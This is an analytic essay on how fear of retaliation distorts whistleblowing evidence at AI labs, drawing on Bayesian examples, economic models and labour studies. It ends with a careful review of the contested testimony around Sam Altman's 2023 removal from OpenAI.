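Suppose first that each of the ten would speak with probability 0.2. The chance that all ten keep quiet is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If 300 of 1,000 such labs have a hidden failure, nobody speaks at about 32 of those 300 or at any of the 700 sound labs. About 32 of the 732 silent labs therefore have a hidden failure, so when nobody speaks, the outsider's estimate falls from 30% to about 4%.

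If fear lowers each person's chance of speaking to 0.02, all ten keep quiet 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), so about 245 of the 300 labs with a failure are silent. That is 245 of 945 silent labs, so the estimated chance that a silent lab has a failure falls only to about 26%. About 110 fearful people would have to know of the failure for their silence to be as reassuring as that of ten people who weren't afraid.

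An outsider hears nothing whether staff have no complaints or are too afraid to make them, so the outsider can't judge from silence alone how frightened they are. *Learning From What You Don't Observe* (2013) illustrates the general rule with symptoms. A missing report makes it almost certain that a symptom is absent if people nearly always report it when they have it, but is almost no evidence if they rarely do. An executive who cites a lack of complaints as evidence of safety therefore also needs evidence that people with complaints would have made them.

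### What does a report prove?

People sometimes report failures that didn't happen, usually by mistake and occasionally out of malice. Suppose each of the ten has a 0.01 chance of making such a report when nothing is wrong. The strength of the evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 should leave an outsider's estimate unchanged, and the higher the ratio is above 1, the more it should raise that estimate.

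Without fear, the chance that at least one person speaks is 89% if there is a failure and 9.6% if there isn't, so someone is about 9 times as likely to speak when there is a failure. Fear can raise or lower this ratio, depending on whom it deters.

| | No fear | Fear cuts true and false reports tenfold | Fear deters only truthful staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of a true report | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
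| Each person's chance of a false report | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Chance of one or more reports if there is a failure | 89% | 18% | 18% |
| Chance of one or more reports if there is none | 9.6% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 9 | about 18 | about 2 |
| Estimate after a report, starting from 30% | 80% | 89% | 45% |

Fear can double the strength of a report, even though each person is 20 times as likely to make a true report as a false one in both of the first two columns. If staff aren't afraid, an outsider should expect about two of the ten to report a real failure. If exactly one person speaks, the ratio is only about 3, because nine colleagues who could easily have spoken did not. If two people speak, it is about 73. Hearing only that "somebody spoke" doesn't reveal how many did. When everyone is frightened, the silence of the other nine means little, and a single report has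 a ratio of about 17.

In the second column, an outsider can put more trust in a report, but a real failure leads to one only 18% of the time, down from 89%. Because most failures stay hidden, the added trust is not an argument for frightening people.

The third column is the worst case, and there are reasons to think it sometimes happens. If a company hunts for leakers by checking who had access to the facts, as OpenAI's tool reportedly does, it can find someone who saw a real failure but may miss someone who invented a claim or repeated a rumour. A truthful employee may also have a career to protect, while someone the company has already fired for other reasons has less to lose.

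But fear can also deter false accusers more than truthful ones. A company can sue over a false claim and use its own records to disprove it, so people with nothing to back up their story have good reason to worry. If fear cut true reports tenfold and false ones a hundredfold, the ratio would be about 180. So besides knowing that staff at a lab are afraid, an outsider needs some idea of whether fear deters people who saw something more than people who didn't. The answer may differ between two accusations at the same company.

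### When witnesses aren't independent

These calculations assume that each person decides alone, based on what they saw. If three of ten unafraid employees report a failure independently, the likelihood ratio is about 1,800. If all ten instead rely on one colleague's word and would repeat whatever she told them, the ratio is 20, whether three of them repeat her story or all ten do, because there is only one witness. A reporter with ten sources therefore has to find out how each of them learned of the failure.

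Silence also becomes weaker evidence when insiders follow someone else's lead. If all ten take their cue from a team leader who would speak with probability 0.2, they all keep quiet 80% of the time. Their silence then lowers the outsider's estimate only from 30% to about 26%, the same as for ten badly frightened people who decide separately. This can happen even if nine of the ten aren't afraid of anything.

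People can also copy each other without a common source. Pei and Strulovici cite economic research, going back to the early 1990s, on people who ignore their own information after seeing what others did. An engineer with no complaint may join in after two respected colleagues complain, and one with a complaint may drop it after two colleagues say that all is well.

In Pei and Strulovici's model, accusations can lose their value as evidence even when neither accuser copies the other. A boss can commit an offence against each of two employees. Each employee knows only about their own case, and both decide at the same time whether to accuse the boss. A judge will convict and impose a severe punishment if it is likely enough that the boss committed *at least one* offence.

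If a single accusation could lead to conviction, two would make it certain, and the punishment is so severe that the boss would never offend. But then the judge would have no reason to believe any accusation, and so would not convict on one. In equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing their own behaviour, the judge therefore convicts only if both employees accuse. The boss can get away with one offence but would risk conviction with two, so commits at most one.

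A real victim knows that the boss committed an offence against her, so she can infer that her colleague has nothing to report. Her accusation will probably stand alone, fail and bring retaliation. An employee who saw nothing but wants the boss punished anyway has more reason to expect that the colleague will also accuse the boss. These incentives discourage true accusations and encourage false ones, until the judge can learn little from a report.

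In Pei and Strulovici's model, each witness becomes more likely to accuse as the number of potential witnesses grows, but the reports taken together become less informative. Their remedy is for the judge to consider each accusation separately and convict only if a particular offence is likely enough to have occurred. Accusations then become highly informative and offences become rare. Where considering accusations separately is impractical, a milder punishment can help, because one accusation may then be enough to convict.

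The result depends on a boss who limits offences to keep each victim isolated. A careless executive who ignores safety reviews across the company would give many employees the same thing to report, so their accounts would tend to support each other. Still, the model is a reason to be wary of concluding that a dozen vague complaints together prove wrongdoing, and it is safer to ask whether each specific event happened.

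### Why a board shouldn't act on every report

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) argue in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* that investigating every report can result in no reports at all. Their model has three players. At an AI lab, these could be a board that can investigate, an executive who may be misbehaving, and an employee who knows whether the executive is. The employee can send the board a message but can't prove that it's true. The executive can credibly threaten to punish the employee if the board investigates.

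Suppose the board investigates after every report and never otherwise. The executive can then infer from an investigation that the employee reported, without seeing the message. The executive has to carry out a threatened punishment only if the employee reports, so a threat frightening enough to keep the employee quiet never has to be carried out, and the misconduct continues.

Fear of retaliation makes the number of reports a misleading measure of wrongdoing. A department run by a ruthless executive may produce no reports, while one with a mild manager and a few small problems produces several. A board that compared the two totals would investigate the wrong department. If reports dropped to zero after the board promised to act on all of them, it might also believe that its strict policy had worked.

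Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the board has to garble the employee's information by sometimes investigating without a report and sometimes not investigating after one. The executive then can't be sure that an investigation means the employee reported. If the executive punished the employee after every investigation, he would sometimes punish an employee who had said nothing, so the employee would have less reason to stay silent.

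In a made-up example, an employee would gain 50 points, through relief or pride, if her report led to an investigation. She would lose 50 if an investigation found that she had known about the problem and said nothing. If the board investigates whenever it receives a report, and never otherwise, an executive can silence her by threatening harm worth just over 50 points.

Now suppose the board investigates 60% of the time when there is a report and 20% when there isn't. If she reports, she can expect to gain 30 points (60% of 50) and suffer 60% of the threatened harm. If she keeps quiet, she can expect to lose 10 points (20% of 50) and suffer 20% of the harm. The executive now has to threaten harm worth more than 100 points to make silence the better choice. Some executives could do that, but others would find it too burdensome or too conspicuous.

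Ignoring 40% of reports may seem perverse, and the board does not have to do it. The threshold reaches 100 in this example because an investigation is three times as likely with a report as without one. The board could get the same threshold by acting on every report and investigating a third of the departments nobody had complained about. That costs more, but it may be the only acceptable version where a report could concern a catastrophic risk.

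The example depends on the employee facing blame for having kept quiet. If she cared only about stopping the misconduct and nobody would blame her for staying silent, leaving some reports uninvestigated would reduce the benefit of speaking as much as the risk. Random investigations would then not weaken the executive's power to keep her quiet.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that a board can use reports it can't verify to judge whether a policy works, as long as it accounts for how the policy itself affects reporting. In the example, halving both investigation rates, to 30% and 10%, leaves the threshold at 100. Because the executive needs the same threat as before, a change in the number of reports is more likely to come from a change in conduct than in fear. If the board changed only one rate, it couldn't tell whether conduct or fear had changed.

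### Can an investigation hide its source?

The example assumes that the executive learns only whether an investigation took place. Real investigations also reveal information through what the investigators ask for. If an auditor immediately asks for the minutes of one unannounced meeting, the people who attended it know that one of them probably talked. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from keeping the message secret. Whoever receives a secret message has to respond in a way they could justify without it. An auditor could ask for the minutes of every meeting that month, which would give the source some cover but leave the auditor with more to read.

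*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) measures how much an auditor's choice of target reveals about whether someone filed a report, with AI developers as one of its main concerns. It assumes a worst case in which the employer knows how the auditor makes decisions, sees every audit and has nearly complete knowledge of what happened inside the company. Its method limits how well such an employer can detect any one report. With a limit of 0.1, the employer's chance of correctly concluding that someone filed the report can exceed its chance of a false alarm by at most ten percentage points. If the employer initially thought a report was as likely as not, its chance of guessing correctly could rise from 50% to at most 55%.

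The board in the earlier example would fail this test badly. It investigates 60% of the time with a report and 20% without, a gap of 40 points, so an executive who started at even odds would correctly guess whether there had been a report 70% of the time. That was still enough protection for the employee to speak, because the executive's threats were limited. If an employer is willing to ruin someone on a mild suspicion, employees need protection closer to Richter and Kusner's standard.

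An auditor that meets that standard by simple randomising can make little use of the reports. Suppose it watches five labs and can audit one at a time, choosing either a lab at random or the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that to stay within a limit of 0.1, it has to choose at random at least 87.5% of the time. It would then audit the most-reported lab at most 30% of the time, compared with 20% if it ignored the reports.

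Their alternative is to add random noise to a running count of reports about each lab and to audit the lab with the highest noisy count. In their simulations this did much better than simple randomising. The noise needs to grow only slowly as the number of planned audits rises, so a lab that attracts many more reports than the others will eventually stand out. But the privacy guarantee covers a single report, and an employee who files two is up to twice as exposed. The method also needs many reports. There are only a few frontier labs, and if frightened staff send one or two reports a year, the noise that protects them could easily hide the difference between the worst lab and the rest.

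## How much does fear suppress reporting where it has been measured?

In the best-designed study of the question, a sharp rise in fear cut safety complaints from the affected workers by roughly a fifth to a third. That is far less than the tenfold drop in the invented example of the ten insiders. If fear cut the insiders' reporting by a third, the outsider who heard nothing from them would put the chance of a hidden failure at about 9%, instead of the 26% that follows from a tenfold drop.

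But the study measured only what happened when people became more afraid than they already were. Nobody has found a workplace without fear to use as a baseline, so the total effect of fear could be much larger. Most of the good evidence comes from low-paid workers complaining about pay, injuries or harassment, and no comparable study exists for an AI lab.

### When workers become more or less afraid

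*Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) uses a US programme called Secure Communities as a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes one group's circumstances but not another's, for reasons unrelated to the question under study. The programme made local police share arrested people's fingerprints with the immigration service, and counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013. It raised the risk of deportation, which gave undocumented workers, and citizens with undocumented relatives, a reason to avoid all officials, including those at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA takes workers' safety complaints and has no part in immigration enforcement.

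Workers had some reason to confuse OSHA with the immigration authorities. In July 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials told construction workers at an air force base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to attend a mandatory safety meeting, and arrested the undocumented workers who came. Complaints from North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers then dropped substantially, while complaints from other workplaces in the state hardly changed.

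Grittner and Johnson compared complaints in agriculture, construction and manufacturing from 2003 to 2016, before and after each county joined Secure Communities, and between local industries with more and fewer Hispanic workers. They estimate that the programme cut complaints by about 18% in an industry with an entirely Hispanic workforce, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. The estimate was 32% in larger local industries, where they could measure the workforce more accurately. Both figures are extrapolations, because no industry in the data was entirely Hispanic. In the fifth of local industries with the highest Hispanic share, which averaged about a third, complaints fell by 9% to 14%.

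Injuries rose by 16% to 30% on the same comparison between all-Hispanic and non-Hispanic workforces, so the fall in complaints doesn't mean that the workplaces had become safer. Grittner and Johnson think employers realised that their workers were less likely to complain and took less care over safety.

The finding on complaints is more secure than the finding on injuries. In their strictest test, Grittner and Johnson compared only industries in the same county and year. The estimated fall in complaints was still 34%, though less precise, while the rise in injuries shrank to 3% and could easily have been chance. They had no direct count of complaints or injuries, so they counted the inspections that followed them. Grittner and Johnson reached the same conclusions about complaints and injuries in a later version of the paper, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021).

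*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) provides better evidence that employers take more care when workers can speak safely. Johnson and colleagues studied US states that stopped employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell, even though this protection should make workers readier to report them and so raise the recorded number. Johnson and colleagues attribute 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of the rule. Employers can't easily hide a death, so a change in reporting is unlikely to explain that result.

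The workers in the Secure Communities study were mainly afraid of deportation. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) came closer to measuring fear of an employer by studying large increases in US unemployment benefits. Higher benefits reduce the income workers lose if they are fired, so complaints should rise if fear of dismissal had been suppressing them. Workers did file more safety complaints after the increases, and regulators recorded more violations and penalties. The effect appeared mainly at firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation was more likely, as one would expect if fear had kept workers from complaining.

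Other explanations are possible. States may be more generous when the economy is weak, and firms may cut safety spending at the same time. The extra violations also don't show that the extra complaints were as accurate as the old ones, since regulators who visit more workplaces will find more violations anyway.

Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, tested whether fear changes which complaints people make. In 2013, North Carolina cut its maximum total unemployment benefit per person from about $14,000 to $7,000. Dahl and Knepper expected workers to become more selective about which harassment they reported, because being fired for reporting it would now hurt more. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles these complaints, decides whether each one has merit. After the cut, the share of complaints found to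 have merit rose by 7 percentage points, an increase of more than 30% relative to other states.

Here, fear made the remaining reports stronger on average, as in the second column of the earlier table on fear and false reports. But a charge without merit may still describe real harassment that was not frequent or severe enough to be illegal, so some of the people who stopped filing probably had something true to report. Dahl and Knepper also have to assume that if harassers behaved worse after the cut, it was only because victims were more reluctant to file. If some managers instead became bolder because their staff could less afford to leave, serious charges would have become more common even if nobody had stopped filing.

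A better-known study, Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), concerns reading rather than reporting. Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from 2012 to 2014. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed how widely the US government monitored internet use. Views of the articles then fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, and went from trending upward to trending downward. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and hardly anyone has been punished for it, so the drop suggests that even a vague and remote threat can deter people.

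This evidence is weaker because everyone learned of the surveillance at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group of readers for comparison. Traffic to articles about terrorism also follows the news. Penney left the article on Hamas out of one analysis because fighting in Gaza in late 2012 had sharply increased its traffic. The Boston Marathon bombing happened two months before Snowden's revelations, so part of the fall in traffic may be interest returning to normal. Penney also compared the articles with others on less sensitive subjects, which showed no similar drop. That makes a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a decline in news about terrorism.

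### Estimating the unreported share

The unreported share is the fraction of wrongdoing or accidents that is never recorded. To estimate it, researchers need a second way of counting incidents that doesn't depend on filed reports.

Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed US retail and food workers about their pay and conditions and found that 38% had experienced violations of labour standards. Of those who had, 26.5% had complained, mostly to a manager, and 1.4% had reported to a state or federal agency, which is about five in every 1,000 workers surveyed. The government might still learn of more cases than this, because one complaint can cover everyone on a shift.

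The gap is even wider for sexual harassment. According to Dahl and Knepper, at least one US worker in 28 says in anonymous surveys that they were sexually harassed at work in a given year, while one in 11,000 files a charge with the EEOC. That is about one charge for every 390 people harassed. Some of this gap is expected, because the surveys include behaviour that isn't serious enough to break the law.

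Surveys are less useful for crimes like accounting fraud, where the people who know about it may be the ones committing it. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2024) instead uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms until 2002, when it collapsed over its role in the fraud at the energy company Enron. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Investors and journalists were suspicious of those companies too, so frauds that would normally have stayed hidden were more likely to come out.

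Suppose, with made-up numbers, that investigators find fraud at 30 of 1,000 former Andersen clients and at 10 of 1,000 similar companies that used other auditors. If fraud was equally common in both groups, at least 30 of the other companies also committed it, so normal scrutiny caught at most a third of them. It may have caught fewer, because some former Andersen clients could have hidden their frauds even from the new auditors.

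A third is also what Dyck and colleagues estimated from the real data. The total then follows from a simple division:

total cases = detected cases ÷ detection rate

If about 3.3% of large public companies are committing a fraud that eventually comes to light, and about a third of frauds do, then about 10% commit securities fraud in an average year. Their estimate has a margin of error from 7% to 14%.

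The result is sensitive to the detection rate. Thirty known cases imply 60 in total if half are detected, 90 if a third are and 300 if a tenth are. A 2013 version of the paper put the share of companies committing fraud at about 15%. The method also depends on whether Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If dishonest companies had preferred Andersen because it asked few questions, more fraud would have come out among its clients even without extra scrutiny, and the estimate of hidden fraud elsewhere would be too high. Dyck and colleagues present evidence that Andersen's clients did not look unusually fraudulent before the firm collapsed.

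The amount of hidden fraud doesn't measure how many frightened employees keep quiet, because auditors, regulators, journalists and investors miss it too. In an earlier study of 216 fraud cases at large US companies, the same three economists found that employees had exposed only about 18% of them.

### Why else do people keep quiet?

In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published a study of patients harmed in hospital. Doctors had identified the cases from medical records, and the hospitals' own incident-reporting systems had recorded only 14% of them. In roughly 60% of all the cases, hospital staff probably hadn't thought of the harm as something to report. Another quarter or so were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time.

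Fear could still explain some of the missing reports. The inspector general got the explanations from hospital administrators, who may not know when their staff are afraid of them and have little reason to say so if they do. But fear probably doesn't explain most of the missing reports, because many of the cases were ordinary complications of treatment, and a nurse who regards a complication as normal has no reason to be afraid of reporting it.

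For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting and finance, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Fear of damaging a relationship was second, at 27.5%, and a belief that speaking up would achieve nothing was third, at 25%. Fear of retaliation or punishment was fourth, at 22.5%.

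The ranking is not reliable, because first and fourth place differ by only three of the 40 interviewees. The categories also overlap. An employee who worries about being known as a complainer may be worried about missing a promotion as a result, which is a mild form of retaliation. Still, the interviews show that many people keep quiet without thinking about being fired.

Low-paid workers seem to worry about dismissal much more. The UCLA Labor Center (2018) describes a survey of Los Angeles workers in which about a fifth had experienced a serious problem in the past year, such as dangerous conditions or pay below the minimum wage, and had not complained. Of these, 59.7% said they were afraid of losing their job and 13.6% feared a cut in hours or wages. But 31.4% thought complaining would make no difference. Some must have given more than one reason, since the figures total more than 100%.

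*Compliance and the Complaint Gap* (Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2024), based on a survey of 980 Californian service workers, warns that people in the worst conditions are often the most afraid to use their rights. If so, a regulator that waits for complaints will tend to inspect the wrong workplaces. Grittner and Johnson found this pattern too. Across most of the industries they studied, more injuries went with more complaints, but industries with more Hispanic workers had more injuries and fewer complaints.

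Some employees have never heard of the official who would take their report. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, list this among the main obstacles for regulators, along with doubt that anyone would investigate. A worker may also leave the complaint to somebody else, since everyone in a factory benefits if a report makes it safer, but only the person who reports takes the risk.

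### What happens to people who speak up?

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked for lessons for AI in whistleblowing cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They researched each case for 1.5 to 3 hours, mostly in interviews and press reports.

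The study found retaliation in 57% to 67% of the cases. The lower figure counts the 17 people who clearly suffered it, and the higher one adds three whose cases were unclear. Between 27% and 37% of the whistleblowers were harassed, and between 20% and 30% were unjustly fired. At least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half but helped those of at least five.

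Beri and Baker warn that their cases are unusually famous and all involve people whose disclosures succeeded. They could not include people who reported a problem without success or who never reported it. Successful whistleblowers are a small minority. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards people whose tips lead to large penalties, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker also point out that 30 is a small sample. Even if the cases were typical, 17 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

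Other groups of known complainants show similarly high rates:

| People counted | Share with retaliation | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles workers who complained or tried to organise | 47.7% | Workers who were too afraid to complain |
| Workers who filed sexual harassment charges with the EEOC | 52% in 2000, 72% in 2015 | Workers who resolved the problem internally or told nobody |
| Beri and Baker's 30 notable whistleblowers | 57–67% | Obscure and unsuccessful whistleblowers |

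None of these figures measures the risk an ordinary employee would face. Suppose 1,000 employees raise a concern with their managers, who punish 50 of them. Most of the other 950 see the problem fixed or let it drop, and only 20 go public. The 50 who were punished have lost their jobs or are angry, and 40 of them go public. A researcher who studies the 60 public cases will find retaliation in two thirds of them, even though managers punished only 5% of the employees who raised a concern.

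In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside their organisation. Some of them may have done so because of how their employer had treated them. Workers who file harassment charges may likewise do so because their employer has already punished them for complaining internally.

The retaliation rate among people who speak can also understate the risk. Suppose another 500 employees in the example stayed silent because their vindictive managers would have punished nine in ten of them. If they had spoken too, 500 of the 1,500, or a third, would have suffered retaliation. The 5% figure would badly mislead an employee with a vindictive manager because it leaves out the people most like her.

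Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, used court records, a professional networking site and background checks to trace up to 1,168 people who had filed lawsuits accusing companies of defrauding the US government. Their sample is larger than Beri and Baker's and avoids one of its biases, because they didn't choose people for their fame. But everyone in it had filed a lawsuit, which most people with a concern never do.

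To measure the risk properly, someone would have to follow every employee who raised a concern, including those whose managers thanked them, and compare their pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues who said nothing. AI companies could do this with their own personnel records. Even then, the result would apply only to people who felt safe enough to speak.

### Do the findings apply to AI researchers?

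Halving unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an AI researcher with a seven-figure shareholding and offers from two competitors. Dahl and Knepper's reasoning suggests that such a person should be less afraid of dismissal than a cashier or a construction worker, because people speak more readily when they can find work elsewhere. It also implies that researchers would become more cautious if the labs hired fewer of them.

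Beri and Baker are less optimistic. They argue that AI whistleblowers may have unusually lucrative careers to lose, and that the field is close-knit enough for them to lose a lot socially as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, had $2 million of OpenAI equity at stake. But the existing studies can't show whether someone who would lose $2 million and could still find a well-paid job is more likely to keep quiet than someone who couldn't pay next month's rent. Being able to move to another lab also doesn't help much if the people hiring there have heard that the applicant is difficult.

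Immigration status may also matter in AI. Many researchers at American labs come from abroad, and someone on an H-1B work visa usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or another way to stay. These researchers are in the country legally and could probably find a new employer faster than most people, so we can't use the drop in complaints under Secure Communities to predict how they would behave. Still, when several colleagues know the same fact, those with permanent residence may be the most likely to report it.

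The hospital study may apply more closely to AI labs than the research on low-paid workers does. Nurses and doctors are skilled professionals who generally want their patients to be safe, and they still failed to recognise a good deal of harm as reportable. The frontier-lab insiders who doubted their own judgement have even less to guide them, because their field is younger and its safety rules are vaguer.

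AI staff may also have less reason to expect that reporting will lead to action. A safety complaint to OSHA nearly always leads to an inspection, according to Grittner and Johnson, while an AI researcher who sees a company take a dangerous but lawful shortcut may have no regulator obliged to act. Of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers, all of whom went on to speak, at least 13 feared retaliation and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act.

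The closest thing to a natural experiment at a lab was OpenAI's release of most former staff from its exit terms in May 2024. If those terms had been silencing people, more criticism should have followed, and the Right to Warn letter did appear within weeks. But news of the terms had also made people angry and given them an eager audience, so the letter might have appeared even if OpenAI had released nobody. The release also did less for current employees, who could still lose their jobs.

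## What did fear do to the evidence about Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. He returned to the job five days later. His main accuser had worried that Altman would shut the complaint down if he heard about it, so the board acted without getting Altman's side. Lawyers and reporters have since examined the events several times, but many of their witnesses still worked for Altman or had left to run competing companies. There is now good evidence that he told colleagues conflicting things, but much weaker evidence about why. No court or published review has decided whether he lied.

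### The disappearing memo

Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board. In October 2025, he gave a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a series of departures.

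Sutskever discussed his concerns with three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman. He also sent them a critical memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

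Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. He left Altman out because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear." He used a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what harm he expected from a leak, Sutskever called it "a generalized concern."

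Sutskever was afraid that his complaint would fail, which is different from the fear that OpenAI's exit agreements caused. He did not say he expected Altman to fire him, and he testified that on the day after Altman's dismissal he was not worried about losing his equity. Nobody can now find out whether he was right, because Altman did not learn of the complaint in time to react. But keeping it secret left the directors with Sutskever's long document and no reply from Altman.

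### How much did Sutskever know himself?

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave Sutskever most or all of his screenshots. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the memo with him and asked how he knew what he had written.

| What the memo alleged about Altman | How Sutskever knew | Someone else who might have known |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati told him what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her | Lightcap |
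| He misreported a colleague's opinion about a safety review | Murati told him and supplied the screenshots | Jason Kwon, whose opinion it was |
| He set Murati and Daniela Amodei against each other | Murati told him | Amodei |
| He retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Murati supplied a screenshot of her review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
| He told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly at first hand, since Altman had told him one of the versions | Pachocki |

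Sutskever had not spoken to Lightcap, Kwon or Yoon about any of this. Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, and he said it "didn't occur to" him. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

The second allegation bears most directly on safety. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed models before release, and the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Kwon thought GPT-4 Turbo needed the safety board's review. Sutskever could not tell Eddy whether the model had gone through the review. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed it, Sutskever said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge."

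He gave up his claim to know what had happened, but he did not say that the allegation was false. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is, and that he now regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation."

Sutskever's memo did suggest people for the directors to talk to, including his colleagues Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. The directors could have treated the memo as a list of leads, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed them up before the directors dismissed Altman, and he did not remember any discussion of doing so.

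Much of the 52-page memo depended on one witness, Murati, though its length could suggest many. If she had misunderstood something or left out context, several sections could have been wrong for the same reason. The screenshots were better evidence than her recollections, but she had selected them, and Altman might have been able to produce other messages that changed their meaning.

Secrecy may explain why nobody checked, since asking Kwon or Lightcap would have alerted an executive who worked with Altman. But Sutskever never gave secrecy as his reason, and people often believe a trusted colleague without being afraid of anyone. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

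### What Murati said under oath

Murati's testimony, which the court played on video in May 2026, is stronger evidence than the memo because she described conversations she had taken part in. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports her saying that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. She checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing."

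The memo contained this allegation in 2023, so Murati did not invent it for the trial. But the memo does not corroborate her, because she was its source. Kwon could confirm or deny his part, and a message in which he gave his opinion would be separate evidence. Even then, Altman might have misunderstood Kwon or been repeating earlier advice. The conflict between the two accounts is good evidence that Altman gave Murati wrong information, and weaker evidence that he knew it was wrong.

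Murati also described a wider problem, with Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Sutskever's story about Pachocki is an example of the same behaviour, and one he knew about without Murati telling him. His account gives hers some support, though the two had compared notes about Altman in 2023 and may have influenced each other's view of him.

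Even reports of sworn testimony can conflict. The Standard reported that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) applied the same words to Musk. She may have used them about both men, or one report may be wrong. The recording would show which, but most readers will only see a news story.

### What has Toner said about fear?

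Toner has given the most direct account of fear inside OpenAI. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said people were scared to oppose Altman because they had known him to retaliate against critics. According to her, two executives began telling the board in October 2023 about experiences they had not felt comfortable sharing before. She said that during the five days of the crisis, some employees who wanted Altman gone kept quiet in case he came back.

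Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, rejected Toner's and McCauley's claims in a reply in The Economist. They wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" and consistently collegial with his managers. They had seen more of him recently than Toner had, but they had not been on the board before the crisis. A chief executive who has just been removed over questions about his candour also has a strong reason to be open with the next directors.

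Toner herself heard what the executives told the board, but she was mostly passing on what others had said about how ordinary employees felt. If she is right about their feelings, few of them would be willing to confirm it publicly.

What happened to Altman's critics afterwards doesn't clearly show whether they had reason to fear retaliation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all lost their seats on the board, while D'Angelo, who had probably asked for the screenshots, kept his. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and had "zero ill will" towards him. Sutskever testified that he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He kept OpenAI shares that were later worth billions of dollars.

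Toner's explanation of the dismissal has become more detailed over time. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that in December 2023 she told the Wall Street Journal it was about trust and had nothing to do with AI safety, but would not discuss specifics. By May 2024 she was giving examples, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes and that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. At the 2026 trial she testified that there had been "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

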